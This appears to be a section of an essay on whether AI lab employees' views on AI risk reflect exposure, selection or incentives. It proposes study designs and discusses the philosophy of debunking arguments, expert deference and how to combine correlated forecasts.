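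A lab panel that shrank at the same rate would keep about 70 of 500 recruits. If individual changes in the risk estimate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a survey of those 70 people could reliably detect only an average change of about 5 points or more. To detect a difference between their average change and that of 70 outsiders, the difference would have to be about 7 points. Each person would also have to answer the same version of the question every time, because Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a date instead of a probability made timelines 57% shorter.

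The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP already follows a fixed group of experts, but it did not start following them before they were hired. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same experts repeatedly may help separate changes of mind from noise.

### Applicants who narrowly missed the job

People a lab narrowly decided to hire probably resemble those it narrowly rejected. Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020), in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education*, used this idea to study a programme that sends graduates to teach in poor American schools for two years. The programme scored each finalist and made most of its offers to people above a cutoff that neither applicants nor staff knew. Finalists just above the cutoff were only 30 percentage points more likely to become teachers in the programme than those just below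 it. To estimate the effect of teaching itself, the researchers therefore multiplied the difference in opinion between the two groups by about three.

One study found that teaching changed what people believed about the causes of inequality. On a 100-point scale of agreement that poor families value education less than richer ones, participants averaged 25 and comparable non-participants 35. *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) applied the same method to more than 32,000 applicants and found that the programme moved graduates' beliefs closer to those of disadvantaged Americans.

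Conn and colleagues also asked whether admission alone could have changed people's views. They estimated a smaller effect for admission than for teaching, but the estimate would have been smaller whatever the cause, because some of the people admitted never taught. A more useful check compared admitted people who taught with those who didn't. The two groups differed on 15 of 19 questions after adjustment for background, but people who turn down an offer may already have held different views.

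Labs would be harder to study, since interviewers discuss candidates and may never add up a score. Researchers could instead compare finalists the interviewers disagreed about. A fellowship such as MATS would suit the method better, because it considers many applicants at once. In either case, the main problem is that rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Only 21% of the Teach For America finalists completed the survey, and people who resent a rejection may answer differently from those who have forgotten it. The result would also apply only to borderline candidates, and a job may affect the most sought-after recruits differently.

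### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's borderline applicants put the risk of catastrophe at 12% on average when they apply. Two years later, those the lab hired say 18% and those it rejected say 13%. The rejected applicants' estimate rose by 1 point without the job, presumably because of news that reached everyone, so the job's effect is:

(18 − 12) − (13 − 12) = 5 percentage points

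Adding academics who never applied would also show the effect of selection. If their average went from 5% to 6% over the same two years, the final gap between new staff and academics would be 12 points. The job would account for 5 of those points, and the other 7 would have existed before the lab hired anyone.

Some rejected applicants will join rival labs. If a fifth of them did, and those jobs changed them just as much, the 5-point difference would be only four fifths of the full effect, which would be 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 points. The rest of the example assumes none did.

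The 5 points still mix exposure with pay, because the lab gave both to the people it hired. To separate them, researchers need people who received one without the other. The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, and its staff don't receive lab shares for doing so. Some lab employees in finance or law may own shares but have little contact with unreleased models. Suppose researchers made the same borderline comparison for both kinds of job, that every group started at 12%, and that these were the averages two years later:

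| | No lab shares | Lab shares |
|---|---|---|
| No access to unreleased models | 13% | 14% |
| Access to unreleased models | 16% | 18% |

Access alone adds 3 points and shares alone add 1, but the two together add 5. The extra point comes from the combination, so shares add 1 point for people without access and 2 points for people with it. A researcher who compared only the institute's staff with the lab's would find that shares add 2 points and might wrongly apply that figure to everyone.

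Real groups would differ in more than these two ways. Lawyers may react to evidence about AI differently from engineers, and people who choose a government salary may care less about money. "Access" in this table also includes the influence of colleagues, since the institute's testers talk to one another too.

### Drawing lots for a new model

A lab could isolate the effect of seeing a new system by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams access at once and the other half access three weeks later. It would ask everyone the same questions before the first half gets access and again just before the second half does. Both halves own shares and work among colleagues with similar views, so a difference in how their answers changed would come from access to the system.

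The main threat to the comparison is that people who are waiting may hear what the model can do, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The lab should therefore randomize whole teams rather than individuals. The delay would also slow some teams' work, and three weeks may be too short for people to change their minds about catastrophe, even if they quickly shorten their timelines.

The lab could open the same lottery to academic volunteers, who have neither lab shares nor lab colleagues. This would directly test the claim that academics would agree with lab staff if they saw what staff see. The claim may become more important, because Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

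### Before and after the money

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave researchers a set of dates on which staff can sell shares. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many at least 60 days. Sales scheduled this way are useful to a study because their dates can't be a reaction to that week's news or to a model the seller has just tried.

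Researchers could ask staff for their timelines every month and compare people who had just sold with those who hadn't. The main problem is that other events on the same dates could also change staff's views. On the day after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened, in a week when other AI shares were also falling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. If staff became gloomier about AI that week, either the sales or the fall in prices could be the reason. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their shares for a year, but they are too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

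An earlier Anthropic share sale would have provided a better comparison. When the company was worth $61.5 billion, it offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee with 25 months' service could sell and one with 23 months' couldn't, though they had worked with much the same models. Anthropic had only about 800 employees then, so few would have been close to the two-year cutoff. But it arranged billions of dollars' worth of such sales while it was private, and OpenAI's were larger, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). A study could pool several future sales at private labs if it recorded employees' beliefs beforehand.

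If lab employees' views on AI risk stayed the same after they sold shares, that would be only weak evidence against the incentives explanation. Someone who sells a tenth of her shares still owns the rest, and she may keep a belief she adopted because it was convenient even after it stops being convenient.

### Leavers and the colleagues they left

In interviews by Field and colleagues, most of the seven current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the four former ones had mixed views. The sample is tiny, and the difference fits all three explanations. The former researchers may not have seen the latest models (exposure), may have left because they were doubtful (selection), or may no longer gain from sounding confident (incentives).

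A better study would match each person who left with someone who stayed, started in the same year, did the same job and gave a similar estimate of AI risk a year before the departure. It would then ask both again a year after the departure. The main problem is that people often leave because their views are already changing, which the earlier estimate wouldn't show. Researchers could reduce this problem by focusing on people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job, or who lost their jobs in large layoffs like Meta's in October 2025.

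Former employees who still own shares are an especially useful group to study because they have lost access to new models but still have money at stake. Anthropic's timetable for releasing shares covers former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. If former employees who sold their shares came to expect slower progress than those who kept them, that would point to incentives, provided the two groups had the same expectations before anyone sold.

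### Answers that nobody can trace

Some staff may hide their views even in a survey that promises anonymity. A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without asking anyone to state theirs. Researchers randomly split respondents in half. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at a university", and reports only how many are true of them. The other half does the same with those four and a sensitive one, such as "I think my company should stop training more capable models". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can tell whether a particular person agrees only if that person saw all five statements and reported that all or none were true.

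Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when they have someone in mind, think that person could learn their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving another. A lab employee could easily meet all four conditions with the employer in mind, particularly at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers. But someone on a safety team might have worried colleagues in mind and exaggerate their own concern to fit in. The two distortions could cancel out in the company's average, so a survey should compare teams as well.

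The main problem with a list experiment is noise, because only half of the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add variation to the answers. With 2,000 respondents, a direct question has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and a list experiment about 4.1, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise. With 1,000 respondents, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two methods only if it exceeded 16 points. Across 30 years of list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually distorted results by less than 10 points. An experiment with 1,000 people at Anthropic, nearly a fifth of those who list it as their employer on LinkedIn, would therefore probably miss a distortion of typical size. Giving everyone two lists would halve the variance, but that wouldn't solve the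 problem.

A cheaper method would be to ask staff the question directly, telling a randomly chosen half that their names will appear beside their answers and the other half that nobody will record their names. Comparing the two groups' answers would reveal strategic statements if staff believed the promise of anonymity. Neither method could detect a sincere belief that someone holds because it suits them.

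### Who has the data

| Data | Holder | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | AI Impacts | Enough lab staff |
| Repeated forecasts from a fixed panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Beliefs from before members took their jobs |
| Dated forecasts and forum posts from before hiring | Public | People who never wrote anything down |
| Interview scores and lists of finalists | Labs and fellowships | Probably any record of risk estimates |
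| Records of model access, pay and share sales | Labs | Beliefs at the same dates |
| Job changes | Public career profiles | Reasons for leaving |

AI Impacts could look for people who answered more than one of its surveys and moved from a university to a lab in between, but there may be very few. If it had invited the same 20,000 people in 2023 and 2024, with independent response rates of about 15% and 10%, about 300 would have answered both times. Only a handful of those would have joined a frontier lab in that period.

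Old posts are probably the best source researchers can use without anyone's permission. Some people at the labs wrote about AI long before they worked there, as Legg did before he co-founded DeepMind and Hubinger did before he joined Anthropic. Researchers could compare such posts with posts from the same years by people on the same forums who never joined a lab. If future staff already expected AI sooner or feared it more, that would be evidence of selection. But people who post about AI risk care about it more than most engineers do, so the result wouldn't apply to recruits who had never written about the subject.

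The labs hold the rest of the important evidence, and they have reasons not to share it. Investors could use a published finding about staff fears in a lawsuit, and staff's answers might reveal how good an unreleased model is. A lab would gain credibility if its staff turned out to have learned from evidence, but it can't know the result before agreeing to the study. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could collect some of this evidence if their work came to include surveys of staff.

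Employees may also refuse to take part, for fear that a manager will recognise their answers or that bad publicity will lower the value of their shares. Some people object to such research altogether. When AI Impacts asked people why they hadn't taken its 2024 survey, only 12 replied, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than the usual $50 and checking whether the extra people this attracts give different answers. At a lab where many staff are millionaires, a donation to a charity of their choice might work better.

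Fellowships have fewer reasons than labs to refuse such a study, since they have no shares to protect and want to know whether their teaching works. Without help from any lab, a programme could ask every applicant next year to estimate AI risk, then ask those near the admission cutoff again two years later. This would measure how mentors and arguments affect the views of people already interested in AI safety, but not the effect of lab pay.

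## Whether the origin of a belief should change how far to defer to it

Nobody has run the studies that would show where lab staff and academics got their views, so readers have to decide how far to trust each group without that evidence. Deferring to someone means moving your own estimate towards theirs because of who they are, without judging their reasons. An unflattering explanation of a belief doesn't refute it, but it can matter when deciding how far to defer.

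### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is true or false merely from its origin. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, illustrates it with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He implied that the Greeks pictured human-like gods only because they were human. Even if he was right, the gods could still look human. Likewise, AI could be dangerous even if everyone at Anthropic feared it only because their friends did.

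Judging ideas by their origin can also serve ugly purposes. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, insisted that how someone arrived at a theory is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Srinivasan thinks Reichenbach was responding to the Nazis' condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

The origin of an opinion matters when the opinion is your only evidence. Suppose two people tell you that a bridge is unsafe, one after inspecting it and the other after tossing a coin. The bridge may well be unsafe, but the coin-tosser has given you no reason to think so. If she then shows you photographs of a cracked beam, how she formed her opinion no longer matters. Lab staff's published results and arguments are like the photographs, but their bare statement that the risk is above 10% is only as reliable as the process that produced it.

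### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a belief loses support because its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Applied to a worried lab researcher, it runs as follows:

1. She thinks AI may cause a catastrophe because of some influence, such as her friends or her pay.
2. That influence has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. Anyone who learns that such an influence produced a belief should have less confidence in it.
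4. So she should be less worried, and nobody else should rely on her opinion.

"Because" can introduce either the cause of a belief or a reason for it, and claims about why someone holds a belief often rely on this ambiguity. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. An engineer who expects rapid progress because she has watched a model's loss fall is in the same position, so telling her "you only think that because you work there" needn't undermine her view. Such claims are also hard to establish, since there is little evidence that jobs, recruitment or pay shaped any particular person's opinion.

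An influence on a belief can have no bearing on whether the belief is true and still be no cause for worry. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) therefore treats which influences are irrelevant and which should worry us as separate questions. In an example from Srinivasan, the theologian William Paley, who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, believed that living things must have had a designer. People born later tend to reject this partly because of when they were born, which has nothing to do with whether a designer existed but gave them access to Darwin's evidence. A job offer can work in the same way. A recruiter's opinion of a candidate is not evidence about AI, but the candidate may learn a great deal about AI on the job.

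The most disputed step is the inference that a belief with an irrelevant cause deserves less confidence. Philosophers often discuss it through the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of facts about the world. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too.

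Vavova thinks that Cohen should worry, and explains why with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill patients, and go home convinced that it works. They then learn that the video contained subliminal cues that made half of them find the data convincing. A volunteer can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so I must have been in the other half," because her judgement of the data is what is in doubt. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. Cohen had such a reason, because he considered the two universities equally good places to learn philosophy. He could have worried less if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, since Harvard students would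 then have been more likely to follow their teacher uncritically.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, sets a narrower condition. He describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement while leaving people feeling confident. She should distrust her calculation even if it is correct. If Oxford made its students accept local experts' arguments too easily by the students' own standards, the students should lose confidence for the same reason.

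But if Oxford and Harvard taught different standards of reasoning and students applied them perfectly, Elga thinks that learning where the standards came from would give a student no special reason for doubt. It would only remind him that any coherent set of beliefs might be wrong. Elga argues that if it were never reasonable to stand by judgements that a coin toss had shaped, no reasonable person could learn that a coin toss had shaped hers. This is absurd, because her parents might show her a video of the toss.

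Part of the disagreement about AI risk is probably about how to judge arguments. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which many safety practitioners take seriously. On Elga's view, a safety researcher who discovers that she learned to take such arguments seriously from a mentor needn't become less worried about AI. But she should become less worried if she notices that she accepts arguments from colleagues that she would reject from a stranger. Vavova's view would also give her reason for doubt if she considers sceptics' training as good as her own, because the disagreement then shows that one group is making an error, and it could be hers.

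Srinivasan doubts that anyone can show a belief is unjustified by pointing to what caused it. Someone trying to debunk a belief this way says that the person holding it believes whatever her education taught her, which is an unreliable method. She replies that she reasons from evidence and that only the other side believes what it was taught. To decide which description is right, we must first decide whether her belief is well founded, so the debunker has to assume his conclusion. His argument may also undermine itself, because his views about knowledge have accidental origins too. However, Srinivasan concedes that someone who keeps a belief despite its accidental origins has to regard herself as lucky.

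### From the believer to the listener

These philosophers mainly ask whether the believer should keep her belief. Most people who hear a lab researcher's warning don't already believe it and have to decide whether to. They can reasonably set a higher standard for adopting the belief than the researcher sets for keeping it.

Under one demanding rule, we should lower our confidence in any belief unless we have independent reason to think we are reliable about such matters. Vavova rejects this rule, and reports that White was suspicious of it too, because it leads to general scepticism. If we set aside everything we believe, we have nothing left to judge our own reliability with. A reader can avoid this problem by applying the rule only to people she might defer to, because she can assess them using everything else she knows. An engineer may reasonably think "I was lucky to join the company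 that understands the danger", but this gives the reader no reason to defer to the engineer, because an engineer at a company that dismisses the danger could say the equivalent.

Some philosophers hold that two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. If they are right, a worried engineer and an unworried professor may both be rational. That would be a reason to respect both, but it wouldn't help the reader decide which to follow.

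A successful debunking argument should return the reader to the estimate she had before she heard the opinion. If she put the risk at 10%, raised it after hearing a researcher's estimate of 50%, and then learned that the researcher's estimate was worthless as evidence, she should go back to 10%, not down to 1%.

### How much one opinion is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement tells the listener:

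LR = P(she says it, if it is true) / P(she says it, if it is false)

The listener multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of how often such speakers reach that conclusion when it is true to how often they reach it when it is false. In an example with invented figures, a reader puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A researcher joins a lab undecided, studies its models for a year, and then says the danger is serious. If researchers like her reach this conclusion 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, and the reader's estimate rises to 25%.

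Exposure to evidence therefore supports deference, provided the evidence would have looked different if the danger were small. If newcomers to the job become alarmed equally often whether the danger is large or small, perhaps because their colleagues talk about extinction, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

Suppose 1,000 students hear the case that AI is dangerous. It persuades 150 of them if AI is dangerous and 50 if it isn't, and all of those it persuades, and only those, go into AI safety. A poll of safety researchers would find complete agreement either way, so selection has made their agreement uninformative (the likelihood ratio is 1). Someone who had followed all 1,000 students could learn a lot from whether 150 or 50 were persuaded.

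If good arguments persuaded the students, selection into safety jobs doesn't make their beliefs any less well founded. But if 100 students would have believed the case because of their temperament, whether or not it was true, even the full count would tell us nothing about its truth. Interviews with ordinary AI researchers, such as the 97 Vael Gates spoke to in 2022, are therefore better evidence of how persuasive the arguments are than polls of people who chose safety work.

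Incentives reduce the value of an opinion in proportion to how readily the person would say the same thing if it were false. Let *s* be the share of people in the researcher's position who would call the danger serious whatever they found. The others respond to evidence as before, so:

LR = (s + (1 − s) × 0.6) / (s + (1 − s) × 0.2)

| Share who would say it regardless | Say it if true | Say it if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
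|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 25% | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 1.04 | 10% |

If even a quarter of people would have given the warning anyway, it shifts the reader's estimate by 6 points instead of 15. The size of the reward matters only if it changes *s*, so a millionaire who would tell the truth regardless deserves full weight, while a poorly paid researcher who would never contradict her friends deserves almost none.

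Pressure to keep quiet makes silence less reassuring but doesn't weaken a warning. Suppose that half of the people in the researcher's position would stay silent whatever they found. The others still warn 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, so the reader would hear a warning 30% or 10% of the time, and the ratio is still 3. A researcher's silence would now lower the reader's estimate from 10% only to about 8%, rather than to about 5% without the pressure. So the silence of staff who have signed agreements not to criticise their employer, or who are waiting to sell their shares, should not reassure readers much.

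Anyone who discounts a belief because of its holder's incentives has to decide in advance which statement the incentive favours. A critic who calls a lab's warnings advertising and its reassurances salesmanship can explain anything the lab says, so his explanation doesn't help a reader decide which to believe. An employee with lab shares has a clearer incentive to believe in short timelines than in any particular risk estimate, so there is a stronger case for discounting her timelines than her fear of extinction. But she also learns more about timelines at work, which is a reason to give hers more weight.

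### A hundred insiders who agree

More than 1,200 lab employees signed the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development, and it may seem unlikely that so many insiders could share a mistake. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that when experts disagree, a layperson should give no weight to extra experts on one side if they would have followed their leader whether or not he was right. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replies that opinions don't have to be independent to carry extra weight, and offers a qualified defence of counting heads. One reason to think Coady is right is that people can be careful about whom they follow. If twenty people each compared several researchers' records before choosing to follow the same one, their choice is some evidence that he is worth following, even if none of them has studied AI risk.

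For numerical estimates, we can calculate what a crowd is worth. Suppose that the errors of *n* people's estimates each have variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent estimates of the same quality has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the crowd is worth:

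m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about 2.

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the errors in a group's opinions have a correlation of ρ, the group's opinions are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, however large the group. If lab staff's errors have a correlation of 0.5, interviewing a thousand of them is barely better than interviewing ten. It would be far more useful to find a few people whose errors have different causes.

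The formula depends on how correlated people's errors are, and agreement alone doesn't show that. Two people who read an accurate clock will agree without sharing any mistake. We can suspect a high ρ among safety practitioners because many of them learned from the same few writers and talk to one another every day. This suspicion doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, so it is the kind of independent reason Vavova has in mind. But nobody has measured ρ, and nobody can measure it for estimates of catastrophe, because there is no outcome to compare them with.

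Two accurate opinions may also be worth more than several less accurate ones. Ten academics whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 count as about five independent academics, and a hundred insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent insiders. The academics therefore deserve more weight if individuals in both groups are equally accurate. But if an insider's error has a quarter of the variance of an academic's, two independent insiders are worth eight independent academics, and the insiders deserve more weight.

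Unanimity inside a lab shouldn't reassure anyone either. According to Vavova, White argues that learning where a belief came from is troubling only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, everyone would agree, but their beliefs would still be unreliable.

### The same test for academics and for readers

Academics' doubts also have origins, including their training, career interests and memory of failed promises about AI. The calculations above apply equally to professors. If half of all professors would play down the danger whatever they thought, to avoid looking like cranks, their reassurance deserves the same discount as the silence of lab staff under pressure. Their errors are also somewhat correlated, because they read the same textbooks and review one another's papers.

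It is less obvious what the professor should do when he meets a worried engineer. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, says that deferring to someone completely means believing what you would expect them to believe if they also had your evidence. So even if the professor trusted the engineer completely, he should estimate what date for AGI she would give if she also knew what he knows, such as how earlier methods stalled after a promising start, rather than copy her current date.

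Elga thinks that if you regard someone as your equal in judging a question, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could come to consider yourself the better judge just by listing your disagreements and assuming that the other person was wrong in most of them. Both sides of the AI debate are prone to this. A professor may infer that lab staff are biased because they expect AGI soon, and an engineer may infer that professors are out of touch because they don't. Neither has a reason, independent of the disagreement itself, for thinking the other unreliable.

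Readers' own opinions have origins too, perhaps in the first book they read on the subject or the friend who recommended it. A reader convinced that lab staff are "paid to say that" can ask whether she would accept the same explanation if it discredited people she agreed with. If she wouldn't, something other than the explanation is probably convincing her. Srinivasan sees no general objection to thinking you were lucky in the history that gave you your beliefs, but suspects that the wrong people tend to think so.

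### The Wright brothers, or everyone who tried to fly

People who trust lab insiders sometimes compare them to the Wright brothers, who were right about powered flight when eminent scientists doubted it. Critics reply that we remember the Wrights because they succeeded. A fairer estimate of how often such people are right would count everyone who worked on flying machines. One French society promoting heavier-than-air flight dates from 1863, forty years before the Wrights' first powered flight.

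The appropriate class depends on the claim. The members of the French society were right that such machines could fly. Any of them who expected to see one within ten years were wrong, and so were most of the inventors who thought their own design would work. Even Wilbur Wright misjudged the timing. He later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The history of aviation therefore supports trusting enthusiasts more about what is possible than about when it will happen. It is no guide to whether the machines would be safe.

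Looking only at aviation also makes enthusiasts seem better judges of possibility than they are, because we already know that flight is possible. People have worked with equal conviction on perpetual motion machines. If enthusiasts for a doubted technology are right in two cases out of ten, a reader would start from 20%, and an insider's statement with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her estimate to 43%. If she counted only famous inventions and started from 90%, the same statement would raise it to 96%. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice of reference class can matter more than the insider's statement.

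No rule determines the correct reference class, so it is safer to try several and use the result only as a starting point. For timelines, newer evidence should soon outweigh that starting point, because AI researchers have a long series of models whose improvement anyone can check. The members of the 1863 society had no machine that flew further every year.

Warnings of disaster can also be placed in different reference classes. Two chemists were right in 1974 when they warned that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, while Harold Camping's followers were wrong about Judgment Day. Counting past cases works especially badly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Every past extinction warning we can examine was therefore false or premature, however well the people who gave it judged the danger.

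### Judging the arguments instead

The best alternative to weighing a belief by its origin is to examine the reasons for it. If you can check an argument yourself, its author's motives stop mattering. Checking is often easier than working out why somebody holds a view. Anyone with some statistical training can study the loss figures that OpenAI published, whereas nobody can observe what its chief scientist would believe if he owned no shares. A field also needs people who check, because if everyone defers, the whole field's opinion rests on a few people's judgement.

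In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, and argues that this is a reason to investigate further. Many claims about the motives of lab staff seem to be of this kind. Learning that a researcher's salary depends on AI progress doesn't show that her forecast is wrong, but it is a good reason to read her argument closely and find out what her critics say.

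Most readers can't take this very far. The case for catastrophe depends on judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and a newcomer who finds it compelling is in much the same position as Elga's pilot, because faulty reasoning can feel exactly like sound reasoning. Even long study may not settle the matter, since the two sides in the 2023 project stayed far apart. Goldman suggests that laypeople who can't follow a dispute may still notice which expert answers the other's objections better, but that would have helped little in the 2023 project, because each side could state the other's case well.

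On the speed of AI progress, readers can defer to people whose forecasts have been accurate, whatever their jobs. Nobody has a track record on whether powerful AI would cause a catastrophe, so on that question readers can only combine estimates from groups whose careers reward different answers.

The method used to combine the two groups' estimates makes a large difference. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' estimates imply a 0.13% chance of catastrophe given powerful AI, and the concerned group's imply 22%. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 11%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, because it takes the square root of the two numbers' product and so treats a tenfold difference the same way at any level. Knowing why each group holds its view might change the weights a reader gives them, but it wouldn't tell her which average to use.
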